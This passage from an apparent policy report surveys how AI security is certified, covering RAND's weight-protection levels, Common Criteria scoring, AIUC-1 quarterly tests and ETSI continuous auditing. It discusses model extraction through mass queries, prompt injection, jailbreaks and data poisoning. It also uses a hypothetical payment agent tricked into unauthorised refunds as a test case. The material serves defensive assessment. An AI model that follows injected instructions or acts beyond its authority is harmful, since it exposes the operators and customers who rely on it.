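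A companion provision, section 1512, requires a policy on AI systems used within the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), counterfeit parts and unauthorised access among the risks the policy must address. The policy was due within 180 days of the act, by mid-June 2026.

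As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published the section 1513 framework. Contractors therefore have no AI-specific CMMC requirements yet, although the ordinary requirements already apply to any AI system that handles controlled information.

When the department writes the AI requirements, it will have to decide how they affect the score. If it made a query limit worth one point and left the deferral rules unchanged, a contractor could receive conditional status without one and take 180 days to add it. At 60 queries a minute, an attacker with access to the model could collect about 15.5 million answers in that time, which may be more than enough to copy the model.

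## Levels defined by the strength of the attacker

A scheme can set its pass mark by the strength of the attacker an applicant's defences must stop, rather than by adding up gaps, as the Defense Department does for contractors. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) takes this approach and defines five levels of protection for AI developers. Common Criteria, the product evaluation method behind the EU's EUCC scheme, also scores the attacker's effort in points. Both tie the threshold directly to a threat model, which HITRUST's marks of 83 and 62 do not.

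### Five levels for protecting model weights

RAND studied how to stop someone from stealing the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Training such a model can cost more than a hundred million dollars, but a thief who has the weights can run it cheaply and without the developer's restrictions.

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources and abilities. Each class includes the capabilities of all weaker classes, and each security level (SL) is the protection needed against one class.

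| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multi-factor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Limits on queries from the same credentials; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
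| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attacks that define its level, but SL5, the highest level, requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system does so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available.

The levels are cumulative, and some incorporate other schemes. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which the Defense Department scores out of 110. A developer with a perfect score would have completed one of the many items on the SL3 list.

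RAND also rejects the kind of averaging that HITRUST allows. Extra spending on software defences doesn't make up for weak physical security or a bribed employee, because each can give an attacker a separate route to the weights. An attacker can also steal the weights from a forgotten second copy on a poorly protected server, however well the first copy is protected.

The levels cover only theft and copying, however. RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection because they rarely help anyone steal weights. A developer could therefore reach SL4 with a model that still follows instructions hidden in a web page.

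### How a measure gets its level

RAND began with a list of 38 attack routes in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. It included a route if there was evidence of real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to attacks that had never become public.

Experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They were asked to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. A measure against a particular route goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that route.

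If the five attacker classes score 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4 for a route, the measure against that route belongs in SL4. If the experts raised the middle score from 1 to 2, the measure would move down to SL3, and every developer aiming for SL3 would need it. In RAND's actual scores, eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

This rule makes the link between threat and requirement unusually easy to follow, but RAND used it only as a starting point. It then adjusted the lists through repeated consultation, partly to add overlapping defences, and describes this as general engagement with experts "rather than a strict formulaic process". The scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong.

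RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and four more had done so before. These 18 know the systems well, but they made up over half the group, and the kind of company they had worked for would have to pay for the security measures.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about limiting how fast a system with access to the weights can produce outputs. Some called such limits extremely useful and cheap in practice, and others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The lower levels therefore summarize expert opinion reasonably well, while the upper two are closer to RAND's own compromise.

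A level describes how well a system resists a single operation, so even a correct level can mislead readers who apply it to a series of operations. If a system defeats 95% of operations and faces 20 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### From RAND's report to targets and draft standards

The most detailed follow-up is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting.

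Its attacker is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect more than RAND did, including research software and the models' inputs and outputs, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

The controls form an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue, and go beyond the explanatory text that NIST's outline for predictive AI adds to existing controls. One of the main measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that a thief who defeats every other protection still can't get them out. The threat largely determines how strict this limit must be. If the weights fill two terabytes, copying them out would take 23 days with a limit of one megabyte a second and more than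 six years with a limit of ten kilobytes a second.

Thiergart and colleagues are much less certain about other parts of the draft. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect hostile content in training data. They require research into detection but acknowledge that the necessary breakthroughs may not come.

RAND researchers have meanwhile applied the levels to a second asset, the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels for protecting this knowledge, based on 44 attack routes. It is harder to contain than weights because it also exists in conversations and people's memories. The researchers note that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques,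 so a claim to be "at SL4" is incomplete unless the developer specifies the asset.

Some developers have set targets of this kind. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protections roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on which dangerous capability a model had reached. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its own ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard aimed to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, but did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. This makes ASL-3 somewhat narrower than RAND's SL3.

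The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) also bases security requirements on the attacker. Providers of the most capable models define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their measures should protect against. The goal must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. That minimum resembles SL3, but each provider decides which other attackers to expect, so two providers with similar models could set different goals and both meet them.

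### How somebody could check a claimed level

No organisation appears to certify any of these levels. RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its facilities, although SL5 is meant to withstand the world's best-equipped intelligence services.

An assessor could check whether a developer has carried out every measure listed for a level. This would be much like the assessments in earlier sections, and would depend on RAND's experts having chosen the right measures. The assessor could also hire people to attack the system. RAND already expects this for SL3, using an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the design and code. If the team gets the weights, the developer's claim to meet the level is false, whereas a failed attack makes the claim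 more credible but doesn't rule out that another team might have succeeded.

This kind of test gets less realistic as the level rises, because nobody can hire 1,000 people with secret expertise for several years to test one developer. A government could come closest. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes independent government attack tests in one of three possible systems for enforcing AI security. In that system, a new law would make the requirements compulsory, and officials would also inspect sites and protect whistleblowers.

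The other two systems rely on outside auditors and regular scans for vulnerabilities. One would authorise developers to supply the federal government. In the other, an industry group would issue certificates and list them in a public registry, much as the Cloud Security Alliance does. Mitch and colleagues rate the industry version's security as only medium-low, because a voluntary scheme must set requirements that the firms it wants to attract will accept. Their ratings are judgements based on interviews and seven existing schemes in fields such as nuclear power and health care, but they suggest that the easiest certificate to create would be poorly suited to SL4 or SL5.

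### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria has a certification system, which RAND's levels lack. A vendor writes down what its product is supposed to protect, an accredited laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than 30 countries recognise the certificates, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review of how these evaluations go wrong.

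The official method, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), measures the effort behind an attack as its "attack potential", which is the sum of five scores:

attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; rising to 19 for more than six months |
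| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0; less than a day 1; less than a month 4; a month or more 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; made to order 7; several kinds made to order 9 |

The access score also rises with the number of copies of the product the attacker needs. It is zero if the attacker can take as long as they like without risk of detection.

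The vendor, or whoever writes the requirements for that type of product, chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, called AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. They choose it by scoring the attacks that the product must resist and taking the highest score. The level determines how hard the evaluators search for vulnerabilities and how much effort a successful attack must require.

| Level | How the evaluators look for weaknesses | Every successful attack must need at least |
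|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Search public sources | 10 points |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also analyse the product, without a fixed plan | 10 points |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focus on areas of concern; public search includes academic research | 14 points |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Examine all the design evidence methodically | 20 points |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Do the same against a stronger attacker | 25 points |

Suppose a company sells a garden camera that recognises birds, and wants to keep the recognition model inside it secret. The evaluators find a way to extract the model. It takes an expert three weeks, with specialised equipment and information that the company shares only under a confidentiality agreement. Anyone can buy a camera and work on it at home.

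| Factor | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 3 |
| Access | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **17** |

With 17 points, the camera meets AVA_VAN.3 but fails AVA_VAN.4. If the company changed the design so that the attack needed custom-made equipment, the total would rise to 20 and the camera could pass AVA_VAN.4, but only if no other successful attack scored less than 20.

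Common Criteria warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The method also scores attacks separately, although one weakness can make another easier to exploit.

Even its own worked example is doubtful. In the example, a terminal accepts a PIN of four to six digits and limits guesses to 60 an hour, so an attacker would need about 42 hours on average to find a four-digit PIN. The method gives this attack a total of 1 and calls it "below" Basic, the lowest rating, but the accompanying table counts anything from 0 to 9 as Basic. The example also describes the access as easy, which should add another point. The terminal fails either way, but similar inconsistencies could matter for a product close to a threshold.

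### Applying the points to an AI model

No official version of the points table for AI models appears to exist. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) sorted attacks on neural networks by their goal, cost and the knowledge they require, which partly overlaps with what the table scores. It also advised evaluators to assume that as little as possible about the system is secret, which would keep the knowledge score low. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) offers a precedent for a specialised version, since it adapts the scoring to one type of hardware.

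The general table already helps with a question that other schemes leave open, namely how much a query limit is worth. Take the earlier example of a large model that somebody can copy with 5 million answers, when each account may send 60 queries a minute. Assume that the attacker is proficient, which scores 3, and needs only public information and ordinary computers, which score 0. If we count only the time spent on queries, the official values give these results:

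| Situation | Query time | Time points | Access points | Total | Highest level met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account, no monitoring | 58 days | 7 | 0 | 10 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| One account, with monitoring | 58 days | 7 | 10 | 20 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Ten accounts, no monitoring | 6 days | 1 | 0 | 4 | None |
| Ten accounts, with monitoring | 6 days | 1 | 4 | 8 | None |

The limit therefore adds little unless the provider watches for unusual use and can tell when several accounts belong to the same person. An assessor who checked only that the system refuses the 61st query would give all four situations the same result.

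Prompt injection fits the method less well. If a hostile prompt is already on the internet, a layman can use it within minutes, so the attack scores 0 and a chatbot that followed the prompt would fail at every level. A prompt might also work only one time in 50. The basic table has no factor for luck, though evaluators may consider it when they justify a different rating. A scheme for language models would have to decide how often an attack must succeed to count as successful.

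Vendors could avoid the problem by leaving prompt injection out of the document that defines the evaluation, because evaluators examine only what that document covers. Patel describes certificates that exclude the parts of a product customers rely on most. Patel also lists AI-enabled systems among the open problems for Common Criteria. The scheme certifies one version of a product in one configuration, so a provider that changes its model every few months would soon be selling a version that nobody had evaluated.

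### What a certified level can miss

A product's certified level shows that evaluators found no successful attack below a certain number of points, but such an attack may still exist. Researchers discovered a serious weakness called ROCA in chips that had been certified against attackers with high attack potential, and others used little more than a paperclip to defeat a certified device for entering bank card PINs.

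Patel gives several reasons for such failures. Evaluators have limited time, and no procedure can guarantee that they will find an unknown flaw. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason not to search too hard. Many evaluations also assume only a basic attacker, although buyers may imagine skilled specialists working for weeks. Patel worked at one such laboratory but acknowledges having less direct experience of vulnerability analysis than of other parts of the process, so this explanation is less well supported than the failures themselves, which are well documented. The documented cases don't show how common such failures are.

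### When attackers get stronger

A threshold based on an attacker's abilities can be no more accurate than the latest estimate of those abilities. RAND warned in 2024 that its feasibility scores described the present and might change substantially. It also thought the scores were more likely to be too low than too high, partly because states keep their best attacks secret.

AI tools have since changed some of the estimates. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether AI helped people with security challenges. Participants, who included technical users, had up to eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

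In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to AI agents publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running them supplied no meaningful security knowledge and did little beyond dealing with stalled processes.

The result is strong evidence that the need for expertise has become a less reliable barrier to attack, and expertise accounts for up to eight points in the Common Criteria table. But these were artificial challenges in which nobody was defending the system, so the result doesn't mean that a novice can now break into a well-run AI company. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that AI may help defenders. Easier access to expertise matters for attacks by states and large groups too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic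 Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) names the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects.

New attack tools could drop a product below its certified level even if the product itself hasn't changed. Suppose extracting the bird camera's model once took an expert three weeks, but new tools let a proficient person do it in five days. The time score would fall from 4 to 1 and the expertise score from 6 to 3, reducing the total from 17 to 11. The camera would no longer meet AVA_VAN.3. If a layman could extract the model in a day, the total would be 7 and the camera would fail at every level.

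Common Criteria allows for improving attackers in new evaluations, since it recognises that freely available tools can reduce the expertise an attack needs. Some national bodies also try to keep the evidence current until the certificate is issued. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) asks evaluators to search the public databases again if their last search is at least 30 days old when they finish the report. But an existing certificate does not change when attackers improve. If a company fixes a new weakness, the updated product may no longer be the certified version.

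RAND's levels can go out of date in a similar way. If AI makes an attack route feasible for a weaker class of attacker, the measure against it should move to a lower level. A developer that met SL3 in 2024 might then need measures from the old SL4 list to stop the same criminal groups. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND report, expects AI to give more and more power to attackers with few resources. Any claim to a level should therefore include the date of the capability estimates behind it, and a certificate could expire when those estimates change significantly.

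Somebody would have to keep the estimates current. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models that use AI's performance on benchmarks to estimate how much it helps attackers. A scheme could use such models to decide when to rescore an attack. But Sperisen and colleagues found that AI agents may soon solve every challenge of the kind in their study, and a benchmark on which every new AI model gets full marks can't measure how much stronger attackers have become.

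## Schemes that test the running system

Common Criteria evaluators attack a product before it gets its certificate, and the certificate covers only that version. AI agents can change from week to week, so some newer schemes keep testing a system after certifying it. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, includes new tests every quarter. The ETSI specification TS 104 008 describes automatic measurements that can run every day. Both rely partly on test results, so somebody has to decide how good a result must be to pass.

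### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed American startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Zeltser, a security executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme has more than 50 controls in six domains: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The society domain covers harm to the wider public, such as the use of an agent for cyberattacks.

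The controls map to threats in MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. As Bregkou's comparison showed, AIUC leaves most general company security to other standards. Zeltser also advises buyers to check for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because AIUC-1 covers the agent but not the management system around it.

AIUC describes how the work is divided in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The audit is annual and the tests are quarterly. Zeltser tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

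*Security*, a page on an unofficial site about the standard, lists the security domain's nine requirements from a version older than the July 2026 release. One requires outsiders to attack the agent every quarter, using prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning. Others cover monitoring for hostile inputs, filtering inputs as they arrive and protecting the deployed model.

Not every AIUC-1 requirement depends on a test. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists a requirement to "implement or document guardrails", which a firm could apparently meet with documents alone. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore based on both test results and the kind of evidence that other schemes use.

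### From a risk to a test result

AIUC gives a hypothetical example of an agent that handles payments, which shows how the controls and tests fit together:

| Step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool |
| Controls | A list of approved tools; limits on rates or transactions; records of every tool call; optional human approval for sensitive actions |
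| Test | An assessor tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope |
| Report | The acceptance criteria, findings, repairs, retest results and remaining risk |

Testing the running system is a much more direct check than asking whether the operator has a policy on refunds. The test may reveal that the agent can get around the list of approved tools.

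The example includes acceptance criteria but no figures for them. If the agent makes one unauthorised refund in 500 attempts, an assessor could treat that as a failure, or as a small remaining risk that the operator may accept. AIUC lets the bank or other institution decide whether to use the agent, but AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. To judge the certificate, a customer needs to know how many attempts were made, how often the agent failed and how many failures AIUC would have tolerated. AIUC's advice to financial institutions supports asking for these figures, because it recommends that they keep a record of test methods, acceptance criteria, limitations and results.

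Few details of individual certifications are public. *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki page, quotes an announcement by the automation software company UiPath that mentions "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios". The number of scenarios doesn't show how many the agent failed, how serious the failures were or how much the scenarios differed from one another.

The vendor also has a lot of control over what the tests cover. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which product to submit and which tools and data connections to include. According to a description published by the Cloud Security Alliance, organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest ones. That is sensible, but a customer who uses one of the company's untested agents gets little assurance from the certificate.

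### A certifier that sells insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certification makes possible. HITRUST also writes its own requirements and accredits its own assessors, but AIUC's additional roles give it more ways to profit from a pass. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's roles create conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the rated companies paid the agencies. Vendors also choose their own auditors, as they do under HITRUST and Common Criteria.

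AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This does distinguish AIUC from the credit rating agencies, which did not have to pay when a highly rated bond failed. The strength of the incentive depends on who buys the insurance and who bears the losses. Suppose AIUC certified 100 agents but insured only ten. A bad certificate for one of the other 90 might damage AIUC's reputation but wouldn't lead to an insurance claim. The incentive would also be weak if AIUC passed most of the risk to other insurers, or if the policies excluded the kind of harm the tests missed.

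AIUC discloses its commercial interest in its submission and says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because if AIUC's tests miss a type of attack, every certified agent could have the same weakness.

Supporters also argue that having no standard is worse. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the consortium behind AIUC-1, says organisations without one have to improvise, "usually poorly". It lists Salesforce, JP Morgan, Oracle and Databricks among the consortium's members. Some of these companies buy AI agents and some sell them, so their support shows demand for a common test but isn't independent evidence that this one is strict enough.

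### The British Standards Institution's schemes

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is unrelated to the German security office with the same initials, is one of the firms that audit for AIUC-1. It conducts the operational controls audit, which covers governance, policies and processes, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

In October 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reported that BSI had also launched its own schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. The role of security differs in each scheme.

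The biometrics scheme covers security most clearly, because it assesses systems against the EU AI Act, whose Article 15 includes cybersecurity. BSI obtained temporary accreditation for this work from the Dutch accreditation body in March (BSI, 2026). The risk management scheme examines how a company identifies and controls the risks of an AI product, using recognised risk frameworks. It would cover security to the extent that the chosen framework and the company's own list of risks include it.

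The language model scheme is the closest to a test of the running system. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes technical testing of a model that a customer has adapted for its own use, in realistic situations and against measurable criteria. BSI presents the assessment as evidence that outputs are "accurate, relevant, safe, and reliable", a list that doesn't include resistance to attack. The review vendor could do well in such a test by summarizing reviews accurately, even if a hidden instruction in one review could change the whole report.

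An older BSI service shows why buyers should ask what a test measured. BSI's services overview, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, says that the AI performance assessment verifies a company's claims about performance, bias and robustness. When the consultancy iVolution passed in January, BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) said its models and datasets were "performing as reported". If a company is tested against its own claims, a modest claim is easier to meet than an ambitious one. BSI added that the result lets users trust the "safety and security" of iVolution's products, but a check of performance claims can't support that unless those claims include security.

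Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify many kinds of product, plan to start a joint certification programme for AI systems in 2027. It will have three types of assessment, according to Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*. The pilot participants included the Baden-Württemberg police, and the TÜV organisations intend to use what they learned from the pilot to settle the final criteria.

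### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

A quarterly test can leave a changed agent untested for almost three months. ETSI's TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes how to shorten that gap by automating much of the audit. It is a method rather than a certification scheme, so the requirements have to come from laws, other standards, contracts or a company's own policies. A separate planned specification, TS 104 216, is meant for assessing conformance to EN 304 223.

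The work starts with a document that collects the requirements for one AI system. The provider then turns each requirement into something a computer can check. This invented example applies ETSI's stages to the query limit:

| Stage | Query limit example |
|---|---|
| Source requirement | The provider makes the model hard to copy through its interface |
| Quality dimension | Security |
| Risk | A customer collects enough answers to build a substitute |
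| Measurable requirement | No account receives more than 60 answers in a minute |
| Metric and threshold | The number of times an account exceeded 60 answers in a minute; the threshold is zero |
| Measurement | A daily count from the interface's logs, and an automatic attempt at a 61st query after each new release |

Software collects the evidence, compares it with the threshold and writes a report that links each result to the original requirement. ETSI requires the provider to specify how often each check runs and how long the evidence is kept. A new model always triggers an assessment, and unusual events such as a security anomaly can too.

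The Cloud Security Alliance's Valid-AI-ted grader couldn't detect that a provider had switched off its query limit, but a daily count would reveal this within a day of a client exceeding the limit. The count can't show whether the limit is set at a suitable level, and it would stay at zero if one person spread the queries over ten accounts.

The choice of threshold therefore matters even more than in an ordinary audit. ETSI requires the provider to justify the threshold by the system's intended use, context and risk classification. The provider also leads the choice of metrics. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts that choice "where applicable", and in a self-assessment the provider is its own auditor. ETSI expects harmonised standards to supply some numerical thresholds, which would reduce the provider's freedom, but the section on acceptance criteria in the draft EU cybersecurity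 standard is too short to contain many.

The provider also supplies the logs. In a certification, ETSI makes the provider responsible for the logs' integrity and the certification body responsible for judging them correctly. A provider that left its largest client's traffic out of the logs could report a perfect result, so the certification body would benefit from sending some queries of its own.

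When a system has several suppliers, they can link their assessments. If OpenAI offered a service that reported its current conformity status, the review vendor's software could automatically fetch that status and include it in the vendor's own. A failure at OpenAI could then show up in the vendor's status without anyone sending a new certificate.

### When the certificate would lapse

ETSI describes a "living certificate" that a certification body's software could renew or revoke as new evidence arrives. If results miss their thresholds, the conformity status must be "either revoked or adjusted". ETSI doesn't set a general rule for choosing between the two, so each certification scheme has to decide how large a failure must be, and how long it must last, to justify revoking the certificate.

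ETSI gives an example of the milder course. A retailer's forecasting model has a limit of 0.20 on an index of how far current data have moved from the training data. The index reaches 0.27 and stays above the limit for three consecutive days. The system becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has eight days to retrain the model and correct the data processing. This is a corrective action plan like HITRUST's, but the customer learns about the problem at once rather than at the next assessment.

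The other example is an assistant that summarises support tickets. The requirement forbids any readable personal data in its answers or logs, but the threshold allows the scanner to find such data in up to 0.5% of them. The scanner finds it in 0.3%, so the assistant passes. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms.

The metric behind that result counts only the leaks that the scanner detects, so a worse scanner could give the assistant a better score. ETSI requires providers to identify sources of uncertainty, including those from any AI in the testing tool. The scanner uses a language-processing model to find names, but the sample report does not include the scanner's error rate or the number of outputs checked.

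The number of outputs checked greatly affects how often a check gives the wrong result. Suppose the scanner is perfect and each weekly check covers 1,000 outputs, so the assistant passes with five leaks or fewer. An assistant that leaks in 1% of outputs over the long run, twice the limit, would still pass about 7% of the checks by luck. One that leaks in 0.4%, within the limit, would fail about 21% of them, or around 11 weeks a year. A scheme that revoked certificates after a single failed check would repeatedly revoke the second assistant's certificate, even though the assistant had not changed. With 10,000 outputs a week, the first assistant would almost never pass, and the second would fail only about 5% of the checks. Waiting for several failures in a row, as in the forecasting example, also reduces false alarms, but a real problem can then do damage for longer.

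### How many trials support a claim about failures

A system that passes every trial in a security test can still have a fairly high failure rate. If it fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence, roughly 3/*n*.

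| Trials without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 trials with no failures, or about 950 with one failure.

Even if a 0.15% failure rate is acceptable for ordinary errors, it may be too high as a security threshold for an agent that faces attackers. If each hostile attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. With a limit of 60 queries a minute, those attempts would take about 17 minutes.

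The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester wrote 2,000 scenarios by rewording 50 ideas, an agent that resisted one version would probably resist most of the others. In the worst case, the test would count as only 50 trials, and the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%. A large number of scenarios, like the one in UiPath's announcement, therefore means little without information about how the scenarios differ.

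Crick (2026) writes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user relying on other people's test results needs to know the conditions of the test, the uncertainty in the results and how far they apply in the user's own setting. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, asked for evidence in September 2026 to help decide which problems in AI testing its new centre should tackle first.

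### Attackers who adapt

The other problem is that attackers look for inputs the developer has not thought of, rather than choosing at random from the tester's list. A failure rate measured on a fixed set of tests provides almost no information about attacks outside that set, however many trials are run.

Repeated testing can make this worse. Suppose an agent fails 30 of 1,000 hostile prompts in January, and the vendor uses the report to adjust its filter. In April the agent resists all 1,000. The vendor may have fixed the weakness, or it may only have made the filter block those 30 prompts. The April score is the same in both cases, but an attacker with a new prompt would find the agent much easier to defeat in the second.

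Keeping the tests secret and replacing some of them each quarter would help distinguish the two. A better test would let skilled people adapt to the defences as a real attacker would, with a stated amount of time, money and access. The result might be that two specialists failed to obtain an unauthorised refund in ten days. That is less precise than a percentage but closer to what a customer wants to know. A scheme could set higher thresholds by giving the testers more time or better information, much as Common Criteria does with its points.

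Adaptive tests are less reproducible than the European Commission wants for its legal standards, since two teams may find different weaknesses. A scheme could use a fixed set of attacks to check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness, and an adaptive test to decide whether the agent is secure enough to certify. The most useful thing for a buyer to learn about AIUC-1's quarterly attacks is probably whether the testers change their approach after the agent blocks them.

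## Evidence on whether certification tracks security

A system can pass every test a certifier runs and still be breached soon after. Finding out whether certified organisations are more secure requires comparing their breach rates with those of similar organisations that have no certificate. According to HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026), 99.62% of certified environments (the sets of systems its certificates cover) reported no breach in 2025, but its comparison with uncertified organisations is much weaker.

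### Breaches in HITRUST's certified environments

The share of HITRUST-certified environments that reported no breach was 99.36% in 2022 and 2023, then 99.41% in 2024. HITRUST also writes that 0.56% of environments reported a breach "over the prior four years". That number matches the average of the four annual breach rates, so it is probably an annual rate. At those rates, an environment that stayed certified for all four years would have had about a 2.2% chance of reporting at least one breach.

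HITRUST gives percentages without the number of environments they are based on, which makes small changes hard to interpret. With 1,000 environments, breaches would have fallen from about six in 2024 to four in 2025, which could easily be luck.

HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Certified organisations must report them under their contracts, assessors ask about them at the interim assessment, and HITRUST monitors public sources. But an organisation that reports a breach may lose its certificate, so it has a reason not to report one, and only r2 certificates, about two thirds of active ones, have an interim assessment. Public sources are also incomplete. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 36 US states require organisations to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 publish what they receive.

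HITRUST's breach figures can't include breaches that nobody has noticed yet. HITRUST cites an IBM study in which healthcare breaches took 279 days to identify. At that rate, a hospital breached on 1 July 2025 would have noticed on 6 April 2026, the day before HITRUST released its report. If HITRUST counts breaches in the year it hears of them, the delay mostly moves them into later figures. But e1 and i1 certificates last only a year, so some will have expired before the breach is found.

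### The missing comparison group

HITRUST compares its result with four surveys in which 40% to 47% of companies had suffered a breach or attack. The surveys measure different things. The UK's official survey counts attacks as well as breaches, and KPMG's covers only companies with revenue above $1 billion. HITRUST gives no time limit for the other two figures, from Talker Research and Munich Re, so they could include breaches from ten years ago.

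The surveys also cover whole companies, while HITRUST counts only breaches inside the certified environment. Suppose a company runs 100 systems, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of a breach in a given year. The company then has about a 39% chance of at least one breach. This is only a rough guide, because real systems share passwords and networks. But a 40% rate for companies and a 0.38% rate for certified environments could both be true even if certified systems were barely safer than other systems.

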